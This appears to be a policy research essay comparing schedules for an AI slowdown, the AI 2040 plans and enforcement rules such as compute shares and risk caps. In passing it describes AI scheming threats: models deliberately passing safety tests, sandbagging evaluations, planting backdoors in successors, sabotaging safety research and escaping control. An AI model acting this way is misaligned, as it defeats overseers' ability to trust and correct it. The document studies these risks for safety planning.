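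The third plan uses an extra year at level 2 to find out whether level 3 is fairly safe. If it is, developers go there for the remaining three years. Otherwise they stay at level 2 until the last year. The delay makes the result about 2 points worse if level 3 is fairly safe and 11 points better if it isn't, so it is worthwhile once the chance that level 3 isn't fairly safe exceeds about 17%. The lopsidedness does matter here, because pausing to check does little harm if developers can still change course afterwards.

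All of this assumes perfect tests. If the tests missed the danger half the time, the threshold would rise to about 22%, which is still low. False alarms would do more harm, since a test that wrongly kept developers at level 2 would raise the total risk from 21.8% to 35.1%.

A margin can also be much narrower than a whole level. In the twelve-step example, developers held at step 12, one step below the limit. Suppose step 13 is their best estimate of the limit, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one step. Then step 12 has a 16% chance of being beyond the true limit, and step 11 has a 2% chance. If the standard deviation is two steps, those chances rise to 31% and 16%, and developers would have to hold at step 9 to get back to 2%.

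Step 9 is below the minimum handoff level of step 11. Poor measurement can therefore prevent developers from using the range even when it exists, which leaves them in much the same position as if the two thresholds really were reversed.

The bell curve is also too optimistic, because it assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely. Saturated capability tests, models' awareness of being tested, and unnoticed faults in precautions tend to make a model look more controllable than it is. A margin has to cover this bias as well as random error.

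Redwood Research makes a related point about handoff. A more capable AI may do the job better but also be more likely to scheme, and Redwood expects the best balance to be hard to estimate both now and when the decision has to be made.

Small increases, like a margin, reduce the effect of measurement errors. Developers can measure again after each one, and an error in a single step leads to a smaller overshoot than an error in a jump of six steps. The pauses between steps might have to be long, since Anthropic published its analysis of the Mythos 5 incident about eleven weeks after AISI first reported it. Anthropic also notes, as a limitation of its report, that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. If they do, even a small step could cross the limit without warning.

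### Misjudgment on a back-loaded schedule

People who prefer front-loading reply that every schedule eventually passes through the same capability levels. On the back-loaded schedule, developers reach them in a rush at the end, with little experience of strong models. They could misjudge the limit just as badly, and they would have to hand over soon afterwards.

The example above leaves this out, because in it the yearly risk at level 3 stays the same however long people have worked there. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 15% and halves with each further year at that level, as developers find and fix faults. Front-loading is again best, with a total risk of about 34%, compared with 41% on the even schedule and still 52% on the back-loaded one, which includes only the first and most dangerous year at level 3.

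It is uncertain whether experience helps that much. People have learned from some failures. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests, and Anthropic ran a very large search of its transcripts after a smaller one had missed something. However, those failures were mild enough to survive, and assuming that the risk halves every year is optimistic if the models also become better at recognising tests during the hold.

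The reply is strongest against a schedule that keeps capabilities low until just before the slowdown ends. It is weaker against the compromise that Calero's theory suggested, in which developers move quickly to a moderately strong model and then progress more slowly. They would gain much of the same experience before reaching the levels where a mistake could be irreversible.

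## Two detailed plans: a lead of months and a deal of ten years

A complete plan for a slowdown needs a schedule that fits with the rivals, the inspectors and the handoff. The AI Futures Project thinks most AI policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which they succeed. Its own attempt, *AI 2040*, compares five plans. Plan D has no slowdown. In Plan C, a responsible company uses its lead to work on safety. In Plan B, the United States goes as slowly as it can without losing to China, and also tries to slow China down. Plan A is a deal between the two countries to raise capabilities gradually, and Plan S is an international halt of at least a few years.

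Plans A and C have the most developed schedules, and both raise capabilities first and hold them later. But they are not independent evidence for front-loading. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote the roadmap for Plan C and also co-wrote *AI 2040* with four others, so the two plans largely apply the same school of thought to different situations.

### A company with a lead of one to twelve months

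Greenblatt and Larsen call their roadmap a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes than a finished product. They imagine a company whose leaders will make large sacrifices to avoid an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but who also lean towards pressing on. In this scenario, a rival will overtake the company within one to twelve months. Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan, and they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable.

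| Phase | Starts when | Capabilities | The AI at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | Rising | Too weak to be a major existential danger or to transform safety research |
| Mitigation | AI makes research labour more than three times as productive, or can do nearly all of a senior research engineer's job | Rising | Able to scheme dangerously, and very useful |
| Pause | AI reaches the minimum handoff level | Held | Capable enough to take over, but not yet trusted |
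| After handoff | Humans hand over | Up to the AI | Trusted to manage AI development |

Some companies may already have entered the second phase. Cotra's very uncertain guess was that AI multiplies research labour at Anthropic by about ten.

Greenblatt and Larsen would start the pause at the minimum handoff level because that is roughly where they expect human understanding to limit any further gain in research. Greenblatt also expects AI to speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because people are more confused about safety and find the results harder to check. In one estimate, he uses the rule

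safety speed-up = (capabilities speed-up)^0.6

Under the rule, as capabilities research goes from 3 to 15 times its old speed, safety research goes from 1.9 to 5.1 times. That fits Greenblatt's estimate that safety research would average about 3 times its old speed over that stretch. Larsen is very unsure how fast capabilities research would be going by the minimum handoff level, and gives an 80% interval of 5 to 100 times its old speed. For that interval, the rule gives a safety research speed of 2.6 to 15.8 times.

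If a company six months ahead keeps one month of its lead in reserve, it can pause for five months. That pause would produce as much safety research as 13 months to 6.6 years of work at the ordinary pace. Building much more powerful AI safely would take 25 to 125 years of work, according to the estimate in the argument for an early handoff described above. The company therefore cannot finish that work during the pause and can only try to make one model trustworthy enough to continue it.

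The bottom of that range is also a problem for the plan, because a speed-up of 2.6 is no better than the average Greenblatt expects during the climb. The pause would then add time but no extra productivity, though the company would still gain from studying the model that will actually take over.

### The lead kept for afterwards

Greenblatt and Larsen see four ways for the AI systems that take over to prevent competitors from building a misaligned superintelligence. If the safe method takes few resources, the systems can share it with competitors, who may then use it. If it takes many, competitors in a hurry will ignore it, and the leading project would have to outrace them, get governments to restrict them, or sabotage them. Some forms of sabotage would amount to the company taking over the world.

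The size of the reserve should therefore depend on the safety tax. A company that must outrace its rivals while using a slower, safer method needs more time than one that can give the method away. But the company may not know the size of the tax until well into the pause, so it cannot fix the length of the pause in advance. It has reason to wait longer if it sees signs of scheming, and less time if it learns that a rival is catching up.

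The company can also try to lengthen its lead. Greenblatt and Larsen would use AI labour, for instance, to develop ways of verifying an international agreement and to show governments the dangers. If this worked, Plan C could become Plan A. AI may not be very useful for much of this work until well into the second phase, which gives the company another reason to want strong models early.

### When to stop earlier or go further

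A company might not be able to contain a model at the minimum handoff level. Even then, Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some risk of losing control on the way up, rather than stop at a lower level, to have more time to make the handoff safe. This goes further than the front-loaded schedule described at the start, which stays below the maximum controllable level. Taking that risk makes sense only if a rushed handoff is more dangerous than a model that the company cannot fully contain.

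With a larger lead, the company could pause both at the handoff level and earlier, but Greenblatt and Larsen think a lead that large is unlikely in Plan C.

Poor security can also be a reason to go slowly from the start. If China progresses mainly by stealing American models and methods, an American slowdown also slows China, so the leader keeps almost all of its lead. The company could then advance only as fast as China would on its own. It might do this all the way to handoff without stopping, or use its remaining lead to pause at the minimum handoff level. The plan, which is normally front-loaded, would then be close to an even schedule.

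Going past the minimum handoff level *before* handing over would make sense if the AI's ability, rather than people's ability to follow its work, limited safety research and the company could still control a smarter AI. It would also make sense if the company had a method it trusted to prevent scheming at higher capability levels. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that either condition will hold.

They also consider a gamble for desperate situations, in which the company gives up early on controlling its models and hopes they aren't scheming. This would leave more time and money for the handoff. If most of the difficulty of a safe handoff lies in making sure the AI isn't scheming, betting that it isn't removes most of the problem, but everything is lost if the bet is wrong.

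To avoid handing over at all, the company could stop scaling, let a rival overtake it and give its safety research to whoever goes first. Greenblatt and Larsen think this might look obviously right in hindsight, but that chief executives would almost certainly refuse. Another way to avoid handing over is to use controlled AI to develop computer emulations of human minds. The roadmap's very tentative guess is that a massive effort could achieve this three to five years after fairly powerful AI exists. That is almost hopeless for a company with a lead of months, but it could just about fit into a five-year hold.

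In practice, Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to scale too quickly past both the minimum handoff level and the maximum controllable level, then hand over too late because they want to keep humans involved. Humans would gradually lose track of what the AI was doing, and the handoff would happen without anyone deciding on it. A front-loaded plan is vulnerable to this failure because it raises capabilities first, which brings profits, and then relies on someone to stop the increase.

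### What a safe handoff requires

Greenblatt describes the goal as a "basin of good deference". The first AI in charge can be imperfect, as long as it is aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better than it is in all three respects. Suppose each generation passes on 80% of its faults to the next. After ten generations, about 11% of the original faults remain. If the faults instead grow by 10% each generation, they reach about 2.6 times their original size. A fairly small difference in the first model could therefore determine whether a handoff succeeds or fails.

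The AI must also be able to do every task that would otherwise hold up the work, and the main worry is again conceptual research. For alignment, Greenblatt and Larsen's best guess is that the AI should be corrigible, meaning it follows instructions given through an agreed channel, such as a political institution, and does not resist correction or oversight.

Developers can test some of this. They can check whether a model rediscovers unpublished results in safety theory, or give it only what people knew in 2005 and judge its strategic ideas with hindsight. They can also train it on some tests and hold back others from different subjects to see whether the improvement carries over.

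A scheming model could deliberately pass all these tests. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore want researchers to study scheming separately, in models where they can recognise it. They expect about half the value of this work to come from models that start scheming more or less naturally, though perhaps in training that researchers have rigged to make it likely. About a third would come from looser analogies, such as a model that expresses conservative views only when it is confident that the user is conservative. The last sixth would come from models that researchers train to behave like schemers. The work depends on its findings carrying over to a real schemer that nobody has caught.

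If they don't carry over, the tests don't work, and developers need a method they have good reason to trust in advance. The leading candidate is to make sure a model can't do the reasoning needed for scheming unless it writes that reasoning where monitors can read it. This might require much more computing power, so a company short of time may be unable to use it.

Outsiders could also spoil a handoff by secretly training the model to be loyal to them. Once the AI is in charge, its goals and the security of its training data matter far more than they did while people were checking its work.

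Time at the handoff level matters because developers have to find faults, correct them and test again. If one round takes a month, Plan C's five-month pause allows five rounds, and a five-year hold allows sixty. The sixtieth round would be worth less than the fifth, since repeated adjustment makes the tests less informative, but five rounds is very few for an irreversible decision.

Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that, during the pause, the AI will plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that it can exploit, in the models that come after it. They worry next about sabotage of safety research, then about the AI gaining political influence inside the company, and less still about escape. The two most serious dangers come from the research that strong models are kept around to do. A guarded data centre does little to prevent either, so other people and other AI systems have to check the work.

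### Plan A: ten years under a deal

In its scenario for Plan A, the AI Futures Project assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments acted decisively. The governments make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead. The plan starts with a pause of about a year, and scaling resumes in January 2030, once both governments are confident that they can prevent the theft of models. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, explains that this date isn't essential because the governments could stay paused if they weren't confident, although the plan does rely on them eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible.

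From then on, capabilities have a ceiling, which Astral Codex Ten describes as rising at the same rate and the same time in both countries. Existing companies still train the models, in data centres that both governments monitor, and people everywhere can use them. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops for about five years at top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

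Plan A's schedule is less front-loaded than the six-year example. It has a one-year pause, a steady four-year climb and a five-year hold. If capabilities start at level 0 and are held at level 100, their average level over the ten years is 70, compared with 83 for the front-loaded six-year schedule and 50 for the even one. So planners who had to work out the details chose a moderately front-loaded schedule, with half of the time spent reaching the hold level.

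The world changes quickly even during the hold. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describe top-expert AI as cheaper and faster than people, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. After five years, that population would be 32 to about 1,000 times larger. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Safety research would gain far more AI workers while capabilities stayed fixed, but governments would have to maintain the hold through social upheaval.

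The research during the hold has two stages. Developers first use AI that they don't fully trust to produce AI that they trust to do honest alignment research. According to Astral Codex Ten, they can then put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. People could read only a tiny fraction of that work, so the second stage depends heavily on the first. Developers would be handing the research to AI years before they hand over anything else, which amounts to a partial handoff. If human understanding will limit research, most of the benefit of Plan A's long hold should come after that partial handoff.

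The full handoff comes around 2040, when people are very certain that the AI is aligned, and it gives the AI much more than the management of AI development. The AI gets what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, while humans keep the "policy layer". Presidents would still make the day-to-day decisions, but the AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them in a coup. One critic complained that it's unclear whether the 2040 handoff is meant as the best outcome imaginable or only the best realistic one.

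Astral Codex Ten argues that there is little need to hurry after this handoff. The deadline came mostly from human failings such as broken agreements, cheating and war, and a trustworthy AI with the final say could prevent these. If the AI decides it needs until 2100 to build superintelligence safely, it can take that long. The intelligence explosion follows soon after the handoff in the scenario only to keep the story moving. On this view, the ten years are for making expert-level AI trustworthy, and the harder problem of aligning superintelligence can come later.

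### What makes the long hold possible

Plan A would keep companies at the ceiling partly by weakening their incentive to exceed it. As 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains, frontier training centres would publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while data centres serving customers stayed private. Competitors could copy an advance almost immediately, so a company would gain much less from making one. This openness would also weaken the incentive to do safety research, which the planners would offset with large subsidies.

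A deal also makes it practical to use safety methods that need much more computing power. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models AI progress with computing power growing by about 180% a year, to 2.8 times its starting level. If that were the only source of progress, a company with a twelve-month lead could use a method needing at most 2.8 times as much computing power before a rival caught up. With a three-month lead, the limit would be about 1.3 times. Better software would raise both limits, but using a method at the limit would still take up the company's whole lead.

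Under a deal, both sides can agree to accept the tax, so neither falls behind. Forethought reports that under Plan A, total computing power rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. That would be enough to use very inefficient methods, but it would also add to the overhang.

The spread of AI to many companies also makes it riskier to spend years at the top level of capability. In *AI 2040*, dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. One opponent of the plan doubts that all of them would use the best available safety methods every time, for years. Suppose thirty companies operate at the top level for five years, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of a catastrophic lapse. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one is about 14%. To keep it below 1%, each company's yearly chance would have to be below about 1 in 15,000.

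Companies would also watch each other, which should prevent some of these lapses. But holding capabilities at a high level for a long time is considerably riskier with thirty operators than with one. The planners accept this extra risk partly to avoid concentrating power in a single project.

### The calendar has slipped

The scenario's dates already look late. According to ronbodkin, the AI Futures Project's median forecast for top-expert-dominating AI is now July 2027. ronbodkin's own model, in which AI improves more slowly at judging which research is valuable, gives February 2029 if nobody slows down. If the earlier forecast is right, AI would reach the level at which the scenario holds it before governments have agreed to a deal.

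Little of the four-year climb would then be left. Governments following Plan A would have to make the deal much sooner, or start the hold straight away with models they had barely tested. Front-loading assumes that capabilities can still rise substantially before the hold, and the room for that is shrinking.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose gaining time by having companies disclose how they use their computing power and shift it from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by one year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up Plan A or Plan S.

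### Plan S and the case for a halt

Larsen describes Plan S as a halt on all frontier progress, intended to last at least a few years. The conditions for resuming vary between versions of the plan and include progress in alignment, working lie detectors, and enhanced human intelligence.

The two camps now agree about the first step. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, another of *AI 2040*'s authors, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating a deal such as Plan A or Plan S. He was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

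The disagreement is about what to do once there is a deal. Lifland prefers Plan A. The version of Plan S that he finds most appealing starts with a halt of at least three to five years, followed by a much slower climb to top-expert AI and then superintelligence. He thinks this version would be much better than Plans B, C and D. His main objection is that the deal may weaken or collapse first, and the chance of that is roughly 35–40% within five years. If the deal collapsed after three years of Plan A, stronger models would already have done a lot of alignment research and might have improved how governments make decisions. If it collapsed after three years of Plan S, people would have had the extra time but got much less useful work from AI.

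Given any fixed amount of time, Lifland would also rather scale up, provided that developers can be highly confident that doing so is safe. The argument depends largely on that condition, because if the confidence is mistaken, the extra research comes with a danger that nobody has allowed for. He acknowledges that Plan A is more likely to end in catastrophe through scaling too fast.

Supporters of Plan S think it would be much easier to achieve than Plan A. Its rule is roughly to train no new AI until there is very strong agreement that doing so is a good idea. Plan A needs regulators to keep deciding which models are safe while AI companies keep advancing. One supporter of Plan S thinks nobody has worked out how to write rules that reliably separate good safety arguments from bad ones, and that Plan A makes sense only if governments become surprisingly competent.

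The same supporter wants to interrupt the momentum of the AI laboratories, so that everyone comes to treat training a new model as dangerous. That might take several years, but Plan A's opening pause lasts only about one. This supporter would look more favourably on Plan A if Washington had a less corrupt government after the 2028 election, or if there were real progress on tools that help the public reason, although such tools may not need better AI.

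Lifland answers that a halt only postpones the difficult judgments, because regulators will need the same skills if scaling ever resumes. A halt would give them more time to acquire those skills, and a slower rise in capabilities would make mistakes less likely, but they would have fewer new models to practise on. I expect a halt would help most if regulators used it to examine existing models and hold companies to real standards, and least if they waited for the next model.

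Another argument for Plan S is that "no new models" is a natural place to stop, because everyone can recognise it without negotiating. Once governments allow new models, any particular ceiling on capabilities looks arbitrary, and somebody will always want to raise it a little. But Lifland guesses, without being confident, that the deal is more likely to break down under Plan S, because stronger AI could help develop technology to keep the deal stable.

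Some people also disagree about what counts as success. One supporter of Plan S thinks it might be modestly worse than Plan A at preventing extinction but better at preventing "permanent disempowerment", in which people survive but AI controls nearly all of the future. Someone who regards that as a catastrophe has reason to delay any handoff until there is much more evidence.

### How many years a halt would need to gain

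The invented research and risk figures from the earlier worked example illustrate why the choice between Plan A and Plan S matters. In this version, neither deal breaks down. Plan A spends three years at level 1, two at level 2 and five at level 3, while Plan S stays at the lowest level for a long time and then climbs more slowly.

| | Plan A, 10 years | Plan S, 10 years | Plan S, 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
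| Years at levels 1, 2 and 3 | 3, 2, 5 | 5, 3, 2 | 5, 6, 2 |
| Total research | 59 | 34 | 43 |
| Chance of losing control before handoff | 15.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Chance that handoff fails, if it happens | 5.2% | 18.3% | 11.6% |
| Total risk | 19.7% | 24.6% | 19.7% |

Given the same ten years, Plan A does about 5 percentage points better than Plan S, but Plan S catches up with three more years at the middle level. A simpler halt could make up for the lost research if it lasted longer or led governments to tolerate a slower climb afterwards, but not if the deadline is fixed.

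The result also depends on the danger at the top level. If the chance of losing control there is 3% a year, Plan A is ahead over ten years. If it is above about 5%, Plan S is ahead even without any extra time. The difference between 3% and 5% is well within the uncertainty about controllability, and having dozens of companies at the frontier could easily raise the risk by that much.

Lifland reaches nearly the same conclusion. If the deal were very unlikely to break down, he would expect the two plans to be similar in value, with Plan S potentially better. Even then, he would want to reach superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because of the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects.

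### How much of the benefit comes from the schedule

One co-author of *AI 2040* gives rough probabilities of a "great future" in three cases. These are personal judgments, not based on a model or data set.

| Case | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A and goes well | 95% |
| Ten-year uniform slowdown with strict limits on computing power | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

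The gap between 95% and 50% can't be attributed to front-loading alone, because Plan A and the uniform slowdown also differ in other ways. In the uniform slowdown, regulators cannot tell safety research from capabilities research, so the limits apply to both. Plan A exempts safety research, includes large safety taxes and has outside experts check each company's work. It also spreads AI among many companies and countries, which affects who holds power in the "great future" as well as whether AI takes over.

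The comparison is also between a well-run plan and a naive one. Governments could raise capabilities evenly and still ban unsafe methods, protect safety research and publish the results. The co-author gives no estimate for that case, though it would be the fairest test of the schedule.

In the worked example, moving from an even to a front-loaded six-year schedule cut the total risk from 30.0% to 21.8%, a factor of about 1.4. As a rough guide, the same factor would reduce the co-author's 50% chance of missing a great future to about 36%. Safety taxes, regulation, openness and good execution would then have to reduce it to 5%. To account for more than half of the tenfold reduction in proportional terms, the schedule alone would have to cut the risk by a factor of more than about 3.2.

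The parts are not fully independent, because a front-loaded schedule needs better regulation than an even one. Someone has to approve each increase in capabilities and decide where to stop. Safety taxes depend less on the schedule, since any verified agreement could include them. They might still be more useful with strong models, whose hidden reasoning would be more dangerous.

Kokotajlo is less optimistic than his co-author. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, he puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, although he thinks every alternative is worse. That leaves at most an 85% chance of a great future. Part of the difference may be that the 95% estimate assumes the plan goes well. Suppose a badly run Plan A is no better than the uniform slowdown, at 50%. The overall chance of a great future is then 85% if governments have about a 78% chance of running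 the plan properly. If they had only a one in three chance of doing so, the overall chance would fall to 65%, and a simpler plan that offered 70% no matter how badly governments ran it would be better.

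## What enforcement does to the choice of schedule

Inspectors can't measure capabilities precisely enough to hold a company to a schedule of capability levels. They can count chips, see what they are running, check when a model finished training, or ask experts how dangerous a company's work has become. To enforce a schedule, governments have to turn it into a rule about something inspectors can assess, and each rule slows progress more at some capability levels than at others.

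The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four such rules. The group wrote it in about a week in August 2026, after more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The rules would apply only to American companies, and the group calls them tentative. The group would begin with a pause, which needs the least preparation, and then move to rules that work better but are harder to run.

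### A full pause

Under the simplest rule, companies may use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers. Chips that aren't serving customers must stay idle, so nobody can train a frontier model. Auditors mainly have to confirm that the customers are genuine, and the companies keep earning money.

A pause adds all its time at the capability level that exists when it starts. A pause today would produce the flat beginning of a back-loaded schedule, while a pause at the maximum controllable level would produce the hold in a front-loaded one. In both cases, governments need another rule for the period when capabilities are rising.

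Without exceptions, the rule also stops companies from running safety experiments on their own chips. The AI Futures Project would like to allow safety research, but auditors would then have to distinguish it from capabilities research, and the rule would no longer be simple. Companies could also use the pause to prepare for a faster restart, for instance by stockpiling training data, and their staff would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

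The group thinks the US government could impose a pause with almost no preparation. One reader replied that no existing statute covers it, and that a new law and the detailed rules under it would take four to six years. Another pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. If the first reader is right, a rule that legislators began drafting today might not take effect until a six-year slowdown was ending.

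### Fixed shares of computing power

A second rule would let companies do some research, but they would have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Calero gives a reason to limit research as a whole instead of only large training runs. According to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, final training runs use only about 10% of companies' research and development computing power. A cap on those runs would leave the search for better methods largely unrestricted.

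For the 70%, auditors must check that companies don't disguise research as customer service. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and send it back. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. The AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this, but would prefer auditors who can see as much as employees do.

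For the 25%, auditors would check only that companies publish the work, because regulators would find it very hard to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. A company that used these chips to improve capabilities would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. However, a company that has to publish everything will keep its best code out of its safety experiments, so the results will apply less well to its strongest models. The group would allow some redactions and start with a 5% minimum, which would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the minimum once the arrangement seemed to advance safety more than capabilities.

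The AI Futures Project simulated this rule with its own forecasting model. The simulation starts at "Automated Coder", the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. It assumes that published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. Most of the time gained from a fixed share comes at fairly low capability levels. The group would rather have that time late in the intelligence explosion, when haste is most dangerous and AI can help most with safety.

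A fixed share produces a capability curve closer to the back-loaded schedule than to an even one, because it slows every stage by roughly the same factor. The early stages take longest to begin with, so they gain the most time. Capabilities still accelerate, and the last stages before handoff still go by quickly.

Regulators could correct for this by tightening the share as capabilities rise. They would need reliable measurements of those capabilities, but a company might train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by retraining the models on the tested tasks and having other AI systems review the company's research. Regulators would also have to start with a looser limit than 5%, because a 5% limit leaves little room for tightening.

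### A minimum age for AI researchers

The group's third proposal would slow AI research by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist it. The group recommends using either this rule or the fixed shares, but not both. In the group's simulations, capabilities rise faster under this rule than under the fixed shares when they are low, and more slowly when they are high.

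The rule has little effect while AI improves slowly, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one, but it has a much larger effect during an intelligence explosion, when a model that old is far behind. The next table illustrates this with four invented steps in capability, each of which doubles the speed of research. The fixed share slows all research by the same factor, chosen so that both rules take the same total time. The starting model is already old enough to use.

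| Months needed for | Full speed | Fixed share | Nine-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 8 | 13.1 | 8 |
| Step 2 | 4 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Step 3 | 2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Step 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

The nine-month rule doesn't lengthen the first step, but it makes the fourth four times as long. The last two steps take 8.5 months under this rule and 4.9 under the fixed share.

The rule also delays the point at which AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get each model before the company used it for research, which would give society some warning. People who doubt that AI will cause an intelligence explosion could accept the rule, because it has little effect if they are right.

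Auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counts as AI research. Exceptions for safety research and monitoring would be useful but create loopholes. One critic adds that it is hard to say when training ends, since companies can keep adjusting a model. The critic also worries that capabilities would build up without feedback from real use about how well the models are aligned.

Without an exception for safety, the rule also keeps the newest models out of the safety research that front-loading is supposed to speed up. This matters most while capabilities are rising. Once they stop, the best model becomes old enough to use after nine months, and safety researchers could use it for most of a four-year hold. But the same model could then also help build a stronger one, so the rule would do nothing to maintain the hold, and governments would need a cap as well.

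### A cap on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project would ideally regulate risk directly. Several independent assessors would get employee-level access to each company and estimate the existential risk from its work over the coming period. If the average estimate exceeded the legal limit, the company would have to change what it was doing.

The added time would come wherever the assessors saw danger. A company with good evidence of safety could advance quickly, then slow down or stop as the evidence ran out, much as front-loading requires. A company could also lower its assessed risk without slowing down, by withdrawing a misaligned model, paying for better monitoring, or keeping its models' reasoning readable. Companies would have a reason to adopt safer methods together, because this would lower everyone's risk.

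The group supposes, for example, that going from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI at full speed would take 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover. Regulation might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping America ahead of China. With three leading companies, each could then add an average of about 1% takeover risk a month. The group acknowledges that this risk is enormous by ordinary standards. American aviation rules, for comparison, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

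A monthly limit on risk must also shrink as the slowdown gets longer. If three companies each run a 1% risk per month, their combined risk reaches 40% in about 17 months. To stay within 40% over 30 months, each would have to average below about 0.57% per month, and over six years, below about 0.24%. A company could comply with a fixed monthly limit during a long hold while the total risk kept growing. Under a fixed deadline, regulators would do better to limit total risk over the whole period.

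The AI Futures Project thinks the risk cap would be the best rule if run well, but also the hardest to run. Companies would pressure the assessors, and nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a compute limit that applies equally to all companies. The assessors might reward precautions against this month's accidents while neglecting long-term alignment research. A badly run cap could also displace rules that are harder to game.

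Such a cap also requires estimates that hardly anyone produces yet. METR's published risk report gave no numerical probabilities, and controllability is hard to measure. Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily, and a critic of the proposals notes that a company could cooperate while the findings had little effect on it, then withdraw access when an audit might stop a training run. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry for this reason.

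In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests settling some of the judgments in advance. Regulators would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have to move resources from that research to serving customers, developing applications or improving safety. This would leave the early rise in capabilities unrestricted and apply restraint later. Even then, capabilities might rise much faster than today, and a company near a threshold would have a strong incentive to dispute the measurement.

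The order in which governments adopt these rules also affects the schedule. If they begin with a pause and spend two years preparing something better, capabilities stay low for those two years. With a six-year deadline, only four years remain to raise capabilities and hold them steady. The AI Futures Project recommends testing the rules before anyone needs them, starting with a 5–20% minimum for published safety research.

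### Policing a hold near the top

Front-loading requires repeated safety decisions, which could be messy. One critic of Plan A imagines an Indian company publishing a dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect that the dataset has also made the model smarter, but the benchmarks don't show it. The American regulator has to investigate while also defending American companies against accusations from abroad. At the same time, it is handling complaints about bias, persuasion and the effect of an ocean data centre on fish. A rule against all new models would avoid most of these arguments.

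AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. That could solve much of the information problem. The auditors would still have to interpret what they saw, and access to known companies would not help them find a hidden project.

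Holding capabilities at a high level also leaves a smaller gap between what is allowed and what is dangerous. In the twelve-step example, a company that broke the rules at step 12 and climbed at six steps a year would reach the controllable limit, step 13, in two months. Starting from step 0, it would need 26 months. Inspectors have far longer to notice a violation when capabilities are held at a low level.

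Stronger AI might also help inspectors review more records or find weaknesses in their own equipment, but it could help cheats too. Forethought worries that a government could use millions of expert-level AI systems to search for flaws in the verification system, and proposes training AI everywhere to refuse such work. That training would make it harder to use AI to test the system's defences.

### Theft and copying

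Once a strong model exists, others can steal it or learn from it. A thief who copies its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, has the whole model. In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on the stronger model's answers, which requires only access to those answers. A government that restrains every company within its borders can still help a foreign rival if those companies keep producing better models to copy.

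The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months in raw capabilities. Much of China's progress depends on distilling American models and using American algorithms, so the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would gain about six months. Both figures are far short of the six years in the earlier examples, so slowdowns of that length need an agreement.

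A front-loaded schedule leaves more time for models to be stolen. If the chance of a successful theft were 10% for each year that models above step 6 exist, the total chance would be about 41% on the front-loaded schedule, 27% on the even one and 10% on the back-loaded one. The 10% is invented, but the AI Futures Project thinks American companies' security is far from able to stop a determined state.

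Poor security is a good reason to delay raising capabilities until the defences are ready. If a company advances quickly today, China may get each model shortly after the company does. If the company slows down while it improves its security, it could have a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most. Plan A's opening pause partly serves this purpose.

Better weight security doesn't prevent distillation. Rules that push companies to serve more outside customers could give competitors more answers to learn from, unless the companies can detect large-scale copying. The Institute for Progress wants federal agencies to help companies detect it and to agree on guidelines for protecting weights.

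Regulators make better decisions when many outside experts can examine the research, but anything those experts publish may help a hidden project. One of *AI 2040*'s co-authors compared three policies, assuming that algorithms and data account for half of all progress and training compute for the other half.

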